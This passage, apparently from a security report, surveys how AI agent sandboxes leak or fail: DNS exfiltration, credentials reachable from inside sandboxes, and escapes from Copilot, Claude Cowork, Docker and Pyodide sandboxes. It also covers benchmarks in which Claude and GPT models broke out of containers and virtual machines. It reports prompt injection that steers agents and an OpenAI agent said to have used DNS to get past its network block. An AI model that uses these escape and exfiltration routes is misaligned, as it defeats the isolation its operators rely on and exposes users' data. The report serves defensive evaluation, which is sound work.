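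Mikhalev repeated the main result on October 21, 2026, six months after Gebala's test, with a private AWS network built to run an AI agent without outside access. The network had no internet gateway or public address, but it still allowed DNS lookups until Mikhalev blocked them. Mikhalev first left the DNS firewall off to confirm that the test could detect a leak, and example.com resolved. Connections to three outside addresses failed, as did a direct query to a public resolver. With the firewall on, the network's own resolver also refused to look up example.com.

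Mikhalev's design had passed its checks on a local test system, where the project could cut off every resolver. The gap appeared only when the design moved to AWS, which supplies its own resolver. A sandbox that is sealed on a developer's laptop may therefore leak in the cloud, even when it runs the same software.

Mikhalev also paired each refusal with a control, which was a lookup or connection that should succeed. Without a control, a tester can't tell whether the network is blocking outside names or is broken.

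In *Responses API Outage*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reported on April 27, 2026 that DNS lookups of six hosts had failed inside OpenAI's API containers. They failed with the network disabled, and also with an allowlist in place when the program tried to bypass OpenAI's proxy. The container's one resolver appeared to answer only internal names. These results fit a sound design, in which a program can't look up outside names itself and the proxy does so only for approved sites.

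However, the developer was investigating an outage, during which lookups would have failed whether or not the design was sound. OpenAI later reproduced the fault and fixed it. The developer's description of the resolver is somewhat better evidence, because it concerns the container's setup. A follow-up on May 4 found most connections working again, but it covered only containers with an allowlist, not those with the network disabled.

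| Test | Environment | How the tester checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust, September 2025 | AgentCore, sandbox mode | Watched a server outside | Lookup arrived |
| Unit 42, by November 2025 | AgentCore, sandbox mode | Watched a server outside | Lookup arrived |
| Check Point Research, before the February 2026 fix | ChatGPT | Watched a server outside | Data arrived |
| Gebala, April 2026 | AgentCore, sandbox mode | Looked up known names from inside | Outside names refused |
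| Gebala, April 2026 | AgentCore, VPC mode, no DNS firewall | Looked up known names from inside | Outside names resolved |
| Gebala, April 2026 | AgentCore, VPC mode, DNS firewall | Looked up known names from inside | Outside names refused |
| Forum user, April 2026 | OpenAI API container, network disabled | Looked up several hosts from inside, during an outage | Lookups failed |
| Mikhalev, October 2026 | Private AWS network, no DNS firewall | Looked up a known name from inside, with controls | Outside name resolved |
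| Mikhalev, October 2026 | Same network, DNS firewall | Looked up a known name from inside, with controls | Outside name refused |

A successful DNS lookup from inside the sandbox is good evidence of an open path. A failed lookup is weaker evidence that the path is closed, because the query may have reached the domain's name server even if no usable answer came back to the program.

A developer can get stronger evidence by owning a domain and watching its name server while the sandbox looks up a new name in that domain. If the query arrives, lookups can leave the sandbox, whatever the program reported. If no query arrives, the developer still has to show that the server would have recorded one. A fully offline sandbox has no permitted outside name to use as a control, but the developer can make the same lookup from a second sandbox with its network on.

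Even this result may not last. AWS deployed a fix and withdrew it within 17 days, so a customer who tested in early November 2025 might have found the leak closed and relied on that result through the winter. Testing each sandbox when it starts, before loading the salaries, would avoid the problem.

### Other providers' handling of lookups

According to Vercel's documentation, its strictest setting blocks all outbound access, "including DNS". Sandboxed code can't bypass this by choosing another resolver because Vercel redirects every DNS query through the firewall on the host machine, as Tuttle explains.

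E2B's sandboxes are most exposed when a developer allows a few domains, because that also lets them reach Google's public resolver. E2B's *internet access* warns that choosing another public resolver opens the same kind of gap, and calls a resolver that the developer runs a safer choice. That resolver is safer only if it refuses to look up names the program doesn't need. If it forwards every query, it would let the salaries out just as Google's would.

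### Later cases and evidence of attacks

Claude's sandbox has also had a DNS leak. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes how a researcher reported the leak to Anthropic and learned that the company already knew. A newer deployment had brought back a mistake from an earlier report. The researcher then went further than the first time and built a two-way tunnel. Like AWS's withdrawn fix, the case shows that a repaired sandbox can start leaking again without its customers changing anything.

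There is little sign that criminals have used these leaks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence of malicious use of the ChatGPT flaw. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the AgentCore leak, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS*, but according to two of the entry's machine-written notes, nobody has reported actual harm. The notes are inconsistent about whether the leak is an incident or only a hazard.

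*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver to send queries to a public chatbot. This is the clearest such use of DNS outside a researcher's demonstration, and it did not involve anyone trying to steal data.

The lack of known thefts is only weakly reassuring, because a victim probably would not have noticed one. The resolver's operator could search any logs it had kept for odd domain names, but could easily miss five lookups from months ago.

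## What can the code reach with the credentials it finds inside?

BeyondTrust (2026) used DNS lookups to take three files out of AgentCore. The files were in cloud storage and nobody had uploaded them to the sandbox, but code running there could read them because the sandbox came with permission to do so. A sandbox can therefore block almost the whole internet and still let its code read a company's records.

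OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment has. This kind of permission is a form of ambient authority.

### Where the authority comes from

On a cloud service, much of the code's authority comes from a role, a named set of permissions. A role might let a program read the files in a single bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3. When a developer attaches a role to a sandbox, the cloud provider creates temporary credentials and supplies them through the metadata service, where any program in the sandbox can request them.

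Developers also put keys into sandboxes themselves, often as environment variables, which are named settings that programs can read. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, code the agent writes can read any environment variable the developer sets. Storing a key in a secrets manager doesn't protect it from this code if the developer then copies the key into the sandbox.

Code needs no key to read mounted data, because the developer connects a storage area and its contents appear as an ordinary folder. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list this as a November 2026 addition to Runtime, the part of AgentCore that hosts the agents themselves. The developer can give each session its own folder or let all sessions share one. In a shared folder, a program could read salaries that an earlier session saved.

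### Why AgentCore's interpreter has a role

AgentCore's ready-made interpreter includes Amazon's command-line tool but no credentials for it, according to Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*. A developer who wants the code to use the company's storage can create a custom interpreter and attach a role to it. BeyondTrust reports that customers had asked for S3 access in sandbox mode. With that access, a payroll program could read the spreadsheet from a bucket and write the totals back.

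A developer can easily attach a role that allows too much. AWS requires only that the role trust the AgentCore service, so a developer can reuse one intended for another part of AgentCore, such as Gateway, which connects agents to tools. Because Gateway may need to read stored passwords, reusing its role may let a program that only adds up salaries read them too.

BeyondTrust found an especially broad default role in the documentation for AWS's starter toolkit, a program for setting up agents quickly. The role could read every S3 bucket in the account and every secret in Secrets Manager, where companies store passwords and keys. It also had full access to DynamoDB, a database service. Some open-source examples of AgentCore interpreters used the same role.

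AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, as available by June 2026, describes a narrower role. The role can download any container image in the account, write logs and call AI models, but the document lists no access to S3, DynamoDB or Secrets Manager. AWS may have narrowed the role, or BeyondTrust may have been describing a different version, so a developer should check the role attached to an interpreter.

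In the second part of its AgentCore study, Unit 42 found that the role the toolkit automatically created for an agent also gave it access to other agents' resources. From one agent, the researchers downloaded another agent's container image, the package that holds its code. The image contained the identifier of that agent's memory, where AgentCore keeps its conversations with users. The role allowed any agent that knew the identifier to read or alter that memory.

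The same role could run code in every interpreter in the account. Each interpreter uses its own role, so an agent without permission to read a bucket could read it by running code in a more privileged interpreter.

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation and now recommends a newer tool for new projects. A prototype that a developer moved into production without replacing its role could still have the broad permissions.

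### What Unit 42 found in the metadata service

Unit 42 found in the first part of its study that AgentCore's metadata service gave out a role's credentials in response to a simple request. Amazon's ordinary cloud machines usually require a program to obtain a session token first and include it in the request.

The token protects against a common attack on web applications. If an application fetches any address a user enters, perhaps to show a preview of the page, an attacker could enter the metadata service's address and receive the credentials in the preview. Requiring a token usually prevents this, because the application can make only simple requests. Unit 42 considered the missing token a serious weakness in Runtime, which hosts an agent's own software and isn't meant to run code from users.

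On February 14, 2026, AWS began requiring the token for newly deployed agents. Developers can also require it on older agents through a setting described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. The requirement also covers new interpreters for customers new to AgentCore. Unit 42 says interpreters now accept requests with or without a token by default, which presumably applies to existing customers.

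The token makes little difference in an interpreter, because a program running there can obtain one itself. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, published later in 2026, shows that such a program can read a role's credentials from the version that requires a token. The study also notes that the role is optional and an interpreter created without one has no credentials to take.

The metadata service also supplied the log-upload address that had led Unit 42 to the DNS leak. Anyone with that address could write to one location in storage that AWS owned, so a program that stole it could do very little. By contrast, a program that stole the credentials of a broad role could read a whole company's storage.

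### Is it a flaw if code can read its own credentials?

Unit 42 does not consider it a vulnerability in itself when code in an interpreter reads the role's credentials. An interpreter exists to run arbitrary code, and the customer attaches a role so that the code can use its permissions. Reading the credentials inside the sandbox therefore gives the code no new permissions.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes 2025 research by Nigel Sood. He noticed that code in sandbox mode reached S3 through its API rather than a mounted folder, so the role's credentials had to be somewhere inside the sandbox. AWS rejected submitted code that contained certain text associated with the metadata service, but Sood easily got past this filter. AWS gave him a similar answer, saying that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles.

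In response, AWS published an advice page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code in the virtual machine can read the credentials, whichever network mode the customer chooses.

The argument holds as long as the credentials stay inside the sandbox, and Unit 42 notes that a sandbox with no route out would keep them there. If they get out, whoever receives them can do more with them than the sandboxed code could. In sandbox mode, the interpreter's code could use the role only with S3, because the network blocked Amazon's other services. Sood copied the credentials to an outside computer, and one of the blocked services accepted them. If the role had also allowed access to databases or stored passwords, anyone holding the credentials could have reached those too.

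The program printed the credentials and the interpreter returned them as ordinary output, so Sood needed no covert channel. In that test, the person who received the output had started the interpreter and already had permission to run code in it. In the payroll case, the output goes to the model, which could pass the credentials to the stranger through a search or email tool.

Even after AWS closed the DNS channel, the code could send the credentials to outside S3 storage, a route Sonrai Security tested, without passing them through the model.

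Stolen credentials also weaken the case for tolerating a slow leak. Sending out a 30 MB file would take about 667,000 DNS lookups, but sending a 1,500-character set of temporary credentials would take only 34. The attacker could then use them to download the file, and anything else the role can read, over an ordinary connection.

Unit 42 describes this whole sequence. Together, tests by Unit 42, BeyondTrust and Sood establish each step, but none shows a stranger stealing credentials through DNS and then using them.

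### Two payroll deployments

Suppose two companies run the payroll program on AgentCore in sandbox mode, after the DNS repair. The first company's application copies this month's spreadsheet into an interpreter that has no role. The second company gives its interpreter a role that can list and read every bucket in its account, so its staff don't have to copy files. The contractor's hidden instruction produces the same hostile script at both companies.

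| What the script might want | One file and no role | A role that can read every bucket |
|---|---|---|
| This month's salaries | Can read them | Can read them |
| Earlier payrolls, contracts and backups in S3 | Can't read them, unless a bucket is public | Can find and read them |
| Credentials that work elsewhere | None to take | Can take them, and they work until they expire |
| Power to change or delete stored files | None, unless a bucket is public | None, unless the role or a public bucket allows it |
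| Databases and stored passwords | Out of reach | Reachable only if the role covers them, by using the credentials outside |
| Storage owned by the attacker | Can write to it | Can write to it |

Sonrai found that an interpreter needs no role to write to an outsider's bucket, so the first company could still lose the salaries. Passing in a single file limits the loss to that file. The company could close this route by using VPC mode with access to named buckets only, or a sandbox with no storage connection. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer supplies a small file of numbers, disables the network, and collects a file containing the total.

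The second company could lose everything it has stored in S3. The contractor doesn't need to know what is there, since the script can list the buckets and search them for valuable files.

A narrower role would be a reasonable compromise. AWS's example role lets code read and write files in one named bucket. If that bucket holds ten years of payrolls, the script can still read them all, so the company might copy each month's spreadsheet into a bucket used only for that job. AWS also advises giving a role no more privileges than the people who can use the interpreter have. So if the payroll manager isn't allowed to open the company's medical claims, the manager's interpreter shouldn't be able to either.

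Recent additions to AgentCore help with only part of the problem. Since October 2026, sessions in Runtime can share a role while each reads only its own data, but AWS announced this for hosted agents, not for interpreters. Since November, a company can set organisation-wide limits on who may use its AgentCore resources, which Sonrai had complained in 2025 was hard to do. These limits can stop an unauthorised employee from running code in a privileged interpreter, but they don't reduce what the interpreter's role can read.

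The second company would also have trouble reconstructing a theft. By default, Amazon's activity log records the creation of an interpreter but not the code run in it. If a thief uses the credentials elsewhere, the activity is logged under the interpreter's identity, and the interpreter may have legitimate access to the same buckets. The company can turn on logging of the submitted code and its output, but in BeyondTrust's test that log contained the stolen credentials, so the company would have to protect the log too.

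### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Some programs need an outside service that requires a key. OpenAI lets developers store the key in a vault outside the sandbox and gives the code a variable containing a meaningless placeholder. The code includes the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key if the request is going to an approved host. If the code prints the variable, it gets only the placeholder.

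The developer lists the hosts that the sandbox may contact and, separately, the hosts that may receive this particular key. A program might be allowed to download files from one site but use the key only at another.

Other providers use similar designs. LangChain runs a proxy outside its sandboxes that adds credentials to matching requests. Docker's *Credentials* explains that Docker Sandboxes keep secrets in the credential store of the developer's computer, and that a proxy selects the one for the service the agent is calling. The recent flaw involving Docker's kits shows that such a proxy has to check the destination every time.

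If the proxy works, a hostile script can't leak the key through DNS or its printed output. The attacker can use the key only through the sandbox, and loses access when the session ends. But OpenAI warns that deleting a key from the vault doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key with the service that issued it. A developer who notices an attack has to end the session and cancel the key separately.

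The vault also requires a network connection, and OpenAI tells developers not to disable the network in a session that uses these credentials. A payroll program that only adds up salaries would be safer with no key and no connection than with a well-hidden key and an open connection.

### What a script can do without seeing the key

OpenAI's proxy approves a key for use with listed hosts, but the list doesn't limit which pages or operations on a host the key can be used for. In OpenAI's example, code uses a key to ask GitHub for the user's account details. A hostile script could send GitHub a different request, and the proxy would add the key to that one too. If the key had the necessary permissions, the script could read the company's private code, delete a project, or publish the salaries in a public project.

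If the service offers keys with narrow rights, developers can use one to reduce the damage. A key that can only read one project can't publish anything, though the script could still read that project and include its contents in the output.

Attackers can also supply their own key, as in Rehberger's attack on Claude. OpenAI's proxy replaces its own placeholder, but OpenAI documents no rule for rejecting a different key. A script containing an attacker's GitHub key might therefore be able to upload the salaries to the attacker's account, even if the company's key stays safe in the vault. Vercel's method, which replaces whatever credential the code supplies, would protect better against this.

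A stricter design gives the code no general access to the service. OpenAI recommends this for tasks that a placeholder can't handle, such as signing a request with a key. The developer's application keeps the key and offers the agent a tool that performs one operation. Sonrai recommends a similar design on AWS, in which the agent calls a function that the developer wrote in advance, and the function has the storage permissions.

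For payroll, the function could return the spreadsheet for a given month. A malicious script or a misled model might then request the spreadsheet for every month. The developer can prevent this by having the application choose the month from the manager's original request, before the model reads the contractor's tab.

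## Has code escaped from the sandbox to the machine that runs it?

Researchers have got code out of the sandboxes of two widely used assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork, and onto the machines that ran those sandboxes. In many other reported escapes, the code never reached that machine. In some, it only gained more rights inside the sandbox, and in one it only read files that the provider had left there.

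Reaching the host matters because the host's own network connection usually stays on when a developer switches off the sandbox's.

### What keeps the code in

Programs depend on the operating system's kernel to open files, use the network and start other programs. Sandbox designs differ mainly in what they put between the code and the host's kernel.

Pyodide is a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, a code format that browsers and some server software can run. A WebAssembly program can use only its own memory and the functions the surrounding program provides. On a server, the surrounding program is usually written in JavaScript and can read files and start other programs. Pyodide also has a bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects. For code to escape, either the WebAssembly engine must have a flaw or the bridge must lead to an object that gives the code too much access. Neither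 requires a flaw in the host's kernel. The bridge is the weaker part, and in Miller and Shapiro's terms the problem is an unintended chain of references.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel gives processes a separate view of the machine and handles their requests directly. A flaw in that kernel can let code out, and so can giving the container too many rights. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes a kernel flaw that let a program change, four bytes at a time, the kernel's temporary copies of files the program was only allowed to read. Code in a container could use this flaw to gain administrator rights on the host. Im's example used Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

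gVisor, which Google developed, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most of the code's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor, and then a way past the restrictions that the host places on gVisor.

Amazon's Firecracker runs each sandbox in a microVM. A program that takes over the microVM's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw either in Firecracker, which emulates the machine's few devices, or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Conventional virtual machines work similarly but have more emulated devices, and so more places for a flaw.

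| Design | What must fail | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Pyodide | The WebAssembly engine, or the bridge to JavaScript | n8n before version 2.0.0; Cohere's Terrarium |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, the container's settings, or a host service that the container can reach | Microsoft 365 Copilot; much open-source agent software |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's restrictions on gVisor | Code execution in claude.ai |
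| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, or the host kernel's support for virtual machines | Amazon's AgentCore; E2B |
| Conventional virtual machine | The software that imitates its devices, the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or a folder it shares with the host | Claude Cowork's local mode |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers claude.ai and Cowork but not the code execution tool in Anthropic's API, so a payroll developer who uses that tool can't assume it runs in gVisor. BeyondTrust identifies AgentCore's microVMs as Firecracker, which Amazon also uses for Lambda. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that large providers tend to use gVisor or microVMs, while much open-source agent software relies on Docker containers because they are fast and compatible.

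Isolating code from the host machine doesn't close a network path that the provider left open. Red Hat (2026) says its own virtual-machine sandboxes stop attacks on the kernel but don't filter network traffic. AgentCore leaked data through DNS even though no code had escaped from its microVMs.

### Three events that reports call an escape

A program may gain administrator rights inside the sandbox. In the payroll case, it could then read every file there and watch the sandbox's network traffic, but it would still be confined to the sandbox, which contains one spreadsheet.

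A program that gains administrator rights inside a sandbox can still weaken it if some of the protections run there. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms in Cowork and says two would survive if Claude became administrator of the virtual machine, because something outside the machine enforces them. The other four run inside, as does the proxy that Anthropic added to stop the Files API attack. The proxy rejects any key except the virtual machine's own, but a program with administrator rights might be able to get around it and upload files to an attacker's account again.

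A program may also read the provider's internal files, such as source code left in the sandbox. This can embarrass the provider and help someone plan an attack, but it doesn't expose salaries by itself.

The third event is the one that defeats the isolation, when a program reaches the host or another customer's sandbox. (In most of the coding-agent cases that Pillar Security reported, the agent stayed inside and a program outside acted on a file it had written.)

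### Copilot's sandbox in 2025

Microsoft gave Copilot a Python sandbox in April 2025. Researchers at Eye Security had Copilot run commands in it and show them the output, and they found a way to gain administrator access.

The user's code ran under an account with few rights, but a maintenance script ran as administrator every two seconds. The script called a helper program by name without giving its location, and the system looked first in a folder that the user's code could change. The researchers put their own program in that folder, and the script ran it as administrator.

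They got no further than the container. According to SecPod, Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate, fixed it on July 25, 2025, and paid no bounty, and nobody accessed customer data. The security blogger at mbgsec (2025) thought Microsoft had done a decent job of limiting the sandbox. A few years earlier, the blogger had used a similar mistake to escape the code sandbox of Zapier, an automation service.

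### ChatMate

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Lahav, who works at the security firm Rubrik, reached the host. Lahav began much as Eye Security had. Copilot refused to run code that seemed to be inspecting its surroundings, but it usually ran the same code if the request gave an innocent reason for it.

The sandbox had no internet access or working DNS, and Lahav couldn't reach any other Copilot session from it. But ordinary code could change the sandbox's startup script, which ran as administrator. Microsoft had fixed a similar mistake in 2025, when mbgsec described the underlying problem as untrusted code being able to change the sandbox's entry point. Microsoft had evidently fixed that case without checking for others like it.

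Lahav thought administrator rights in a disposable sandbox with no network had little impact, but those rights made it possible to watch the sandbox's traffic. The traffic showed that Copilot was using Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a product that anyone can rent from Microsoft. Lahav could then study an identical sandbox without going through a chatbot.

The escape went through a Microsoft service on the host that helps containers start before their images have finished downloading. Code inside the containers was never meant to use the service, but the sandbox could reach it, and it accepted requests without a password. It also ran as administrator and didn't properly check the names it received, so a request could make it write files elsewhere on the host. Lahav eventually used this to run a program on the host as administrator, without needing a flaw in the kernel.

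Microsoft had cut off the container's network but not the host's, so Lahav's code could now connect to the internet. An attacker could have collected any document the user gave Copilot to process in that session.

Lahav then found a more damaging use for the connection, which was to control Copilot itself. Copilot reads the output of the programs it runs, and a prompt injection in the original poisoned document could make it treat that output as instructions. An attacker could therefore send Copilot one question after another over the connection and read the answers. Copilot would answer using the victim's access to email, files and calendar, and almost none of that data ever enters the sandbox.

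Lahav recorded the final demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so it uses a simulated internet connection to the attacker. According to Lahav, everything else in the recording is real.

Lahav reported the problems on February 10, 2026. Microsoft fixed the one inside the sandbox on March 19 and the one on the host in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 bounty. In June, it published *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The advisory rates the host flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and critical on Microsoft's own scale, and lists it as not exploited.

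The advisory names only Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs customers' own containers and had the same flaw. It tells those customers to install an update. A company searching Microsoft's list of flaws for Copilot could easily miss the advisory.

Lahav presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to benarent's notes on the talk, Lahav recommended that cloud providers limit what containers can reach on the host's network and secure internal services as carefully as public-facing ones.

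### Gemini's source code and two Pyodide sandboxes

In March 2025, researchers from the security firm Lupin & Holmes described reading some of Google's internal source code from Gemini's Python sandbox. Google had left the code there in a large program file, and the researchers copied it out piece by piece through the interpreter's printed output, the same legitimate channel that would return the payroll totals. They did not reach the host or another user.

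Flaws in Pyodide sandboxes have received much higher severity scores. n8n, an automation program that many companies run on their own servers, used Pyodide to run Python that users added to a workflow. A flaw, CVE-2025-68668, let anyone with permission to edit workflows run commands on the server with the same rights as n8n. It has a severity score of 9.9, and n8n fixed it in version 2.0.0. By the definitions above, the code reached the host, but if a company ran n8n inside a container, the code would have reached only that container.

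Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, ran Pyodide inside a Docker container. A flaw, CVE-2026-5752, let Python code get into the surrounding JavaScript program and run commands as administrator inside the container. The container still separated that code from the host. Cohere had stopped actively maintaining Terrarium, so users couldn't count on a fix.

Terrarium's flaw scored higher for severity than ChatMate's (9.3 versus 8.8), although the code didn't get as far. A severity score reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw and what it damages in the affected product. A developer can't tell from the score which boundary failed or whether there is another behind it.

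### Claude Cowork on Macs

Headlines in July 2026 described the same attack, which the security firm Accomplish AI called SharedRoot, in two ways. Some said that Claude Cowork had escaped to a Mac, and others that an AI agent had escaped a Linux virtual machine. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* both name Cowork, Accomplish AI and the kernel flaw CVE-2026-46331.

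Cowork's local mode ran code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. Researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. Without any permission prompt to the user, the agent used a kernel flaw to become administrator of the virtual machine. It could then read and write files all over the Mac, including keys for logging in to other computers and cloud services.

Administrator rights inside a virtual machine shouldn't normally be enough to reach the host. They were enough in Cowork because the virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only its administrator could use. A flaw inside the virtual machine could therefore expose the rest of the Mac. Anthropic had written in May that Cowork made only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder visible to the virtual machine. That may have been accurate for the account Claude normally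 ran under, or Anthropic may have changed the design.

Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, more than five weeks before Accomplish AI published its findings on July 23, according to SC Media UK. Cowork's virtual machine was probably still using an older kernel. SC Media UK calls the flaw a zero-day, even though that term means a flaw that has no fix yet. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8.

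Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not fix the local mode directly. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed unless they tighten its settings. In the payroll case, the cloud version would protect the manager's other files from this attack, but the salaries would then be on Anthropic's machines, where the manager can't check the isolation.

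### A separate Cowork case on Windows

Another security company, Armadin, reported a different problem three weeks earlier. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) explains that a program already running on a Windows computer could send commands into Cowork's virtual machine as its administrator. The program could also replace the list of allowed domains with a rule that allowed every domain.

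This attack starts on the host and goes into the virtual machine, so it isn't an escape to the host, although the headline suggests one. The code broke out of a smaller sandbox inside the virtual machine. Anthropic doesn't consider the attack a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for file access, since such an attacker could probably read the user's documents anyway. But the virtual machine might help the attacker steal data unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that companies' security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and that its logs, which administrators can collect afterwards, are no substitute for live monitoring.

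### Shared folders

Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in microVMs and let them work in a folder on the user's computer. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a September 2026 flaw, rated 9.4 for severity, that let code in the microVM read and change other files on a Mac and possibly run programs there. The folder-sharing software checked which file the code was asking for, but the code could redirect the request to a different file. A similar flaw, rated 8.7, let code connect to other programs on the host. In both cases, the code could reach the host without breaking the microVM's isolation.

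Anthropic had warned about this type of mistake in May. It advised working out which file a request really leads to before deciding whether to allow it.

Hosted sandboxes such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's avoid much of this risk for the customer because the application sends them copies of files.

Anthropic concluded from its own experience that standard isolation software had held and the parts it had built itself had failed. ChatMate fits this pattern, since the flaw was in Microsoft's own service and not in the container software. But SharedRoot needed a flaw in the Linux kernel as well as Cowork's connection to the Mac's files, and Copy Fail was entirely a kernel flaw.

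| Case | How far the code got | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Eye Security (2025) | Administrator of the container | Moderate | Fixed July 25, 2025 |
| Copilot, ChatMate (2026) | The host | 8.8 | Fixed by mid-April 2026 |
| Gemini (2025) | Google's internal files in the sandbox | No score | The isolation had not failed |
| n8n | The host, or the container that ran n8n | 9.9 | Fixed in version 2.0.0 |
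| Terrarium | Administrator of the container | 9.3 | Project no longer actively maintained |
| Cowork on Macs, SharedRoot (2026) | The host | 7.8 for the kernel flaw | Kernel fixed in mid-June; Cowork now uses the cloud by default |
| Cowork on Windows, Armadin (2026) | Administrator of the virtual machine, starting from the host | No score | Anthropic disputes that it is a flaw |
| Docker Sandboxes on Macs (2026) | Files on the host | 9.4 | Published September 15, 2026 |

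### Did any of these cases reach another customer?

After getting onto Copilot's host, Lahav looked for other customers' containers and found none. The host was itself a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, so Lahav was still separated from the physical computer.

Other providers may arrange their machines differently. senyuuri's *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* points out that container services often put many customers on a shared Kubernetes cluster, so the host is rarely the boundary between customers. An attacker who escapes to such a host may find other people's containers running there. A payroll developer choosing a provider should ask whether customers share hosts, as well as whether the provider uses gVisor or Firecracker.

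These cases are only weak evidence that the boundary between customers is strong. Researchers usually work in their own accounts and have good reason to stop before opening another customer's data. Thefts could also go unnoticed, as with the DNS leaks. The ChatMate case is more encouraging than the others because Lahav looked for other customers after taking over the host.

### Can AI agents find their own way out?

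Lahav's escape took months, including one when the project was on hold. AI agents can now do some of this work themselves, so an attacker might only need to hide an instruction to escape the sandbox and leave the agent to work out how.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench to measure this ability, which Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues describe in their paper. An agent is given control of a container and escapes if it reads a protected file on the host, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. Becoming administrator of the container isn't enough. The container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, which acts as the host for the test and keeps a successful agent away from real systems.

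The benchmark's 18 scenarios cover the kernel, the software that runs each container, and the software that manages groups of containers. Some contain a simple configuration mistake, such as a container with far too many rights, and others require the agent to exploit several flaws in the kernel or the container software. Because each scenario contains a known type of weakness, a high score would mean that an agent can find and exploit such weaknesses. It wouldn't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained sandbox, which may have none of them.

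*AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article by Arnaud Fanthomme, a researcher at the security company Escape, presents the company's test of eleven containers. Nine had a configuration mistake. The other two were well configured, one as an ordinary hardened container and the other with the same setup plus gVisor. Four Claude models made 63 attempts in total to read a file on the host, with a budget of $2 per attempt.

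| Model | Escapes from the first eight misconfigured containers | Ninth misconfigured container | Two hardened containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 8 | Escaped | Both held |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 8 | Held | Both held |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 8 | Held | Both held |
| Claude Haiku | 5 of 8 | Held | Both held |

Even the weakest model, Haiku, escaped from the five easiest containers on its first try. Each escape took under four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. Sonnet needed less than a minute for each. A developer who makes one of these mistakes should assume that almost any current agent could escape.

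Haiku was the cheapest model per token, but it cost more than twice as much as Sonnet over the first eight containers and the two hardened ones, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily save money by using a smaller model. When the stronger models couldn't escape a container, they stopped after trying between 7 and 22 things.

Escape told the models that this was an authorised exercise and that they had to get out of the container, so the test measured what they could do, not what they would do unprompted. (Incidents during AI companies' own evaluations, such as those in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, say more about that.)

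The result for the hardened containers is encouraging but limited. The 63 quick attempts failed, but each of the eleven containers faced fewer than six on average, and no attempt could cost more than $2. The test didn't measure what an agent could do with more time.

### Twelve hours against a virtual machine

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a much longer attempt. In August, a researcher at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on its Linux host.

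The researcher counts three escapes, but the first attempt only froze the host. The agent had written its own exploit for a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. After the researcher installed the latest updates, the agent escaped through the software that provides the virtual machine's network connection. It combined a known flaw with another that the developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. Neither fix had reached the researcher's version of Linux.

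The researcher then rebuilt the virtual-machine software from the newest source code, leaving out unneeded features. Over about 12 hours, the agent found a new way out, using three flaws that nobody had reported and one that Linux developers had fixed but the researcher's system still had.

The agent didn't escape from Firecracker, but it froze the host again, using kernel flaws that already had fixes. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time. Freezing a host doesn't leak data such as salaries, but on a shared machine it would interrupt every customer's work.

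Some details of the test favoured the agent. The researcher used an older version of Linux and switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the agent's attempt to use those flaws was too unreliable to work. The agent also started outside the virtual machine and controlled it remotely, because the researcher expected crashes. This setup could have let the agent cheat, but the researcher could check the finished exploit for signs of that. The test covered one model on one computer, so it shows that such an escape is possible but not how often an agent would manage it.

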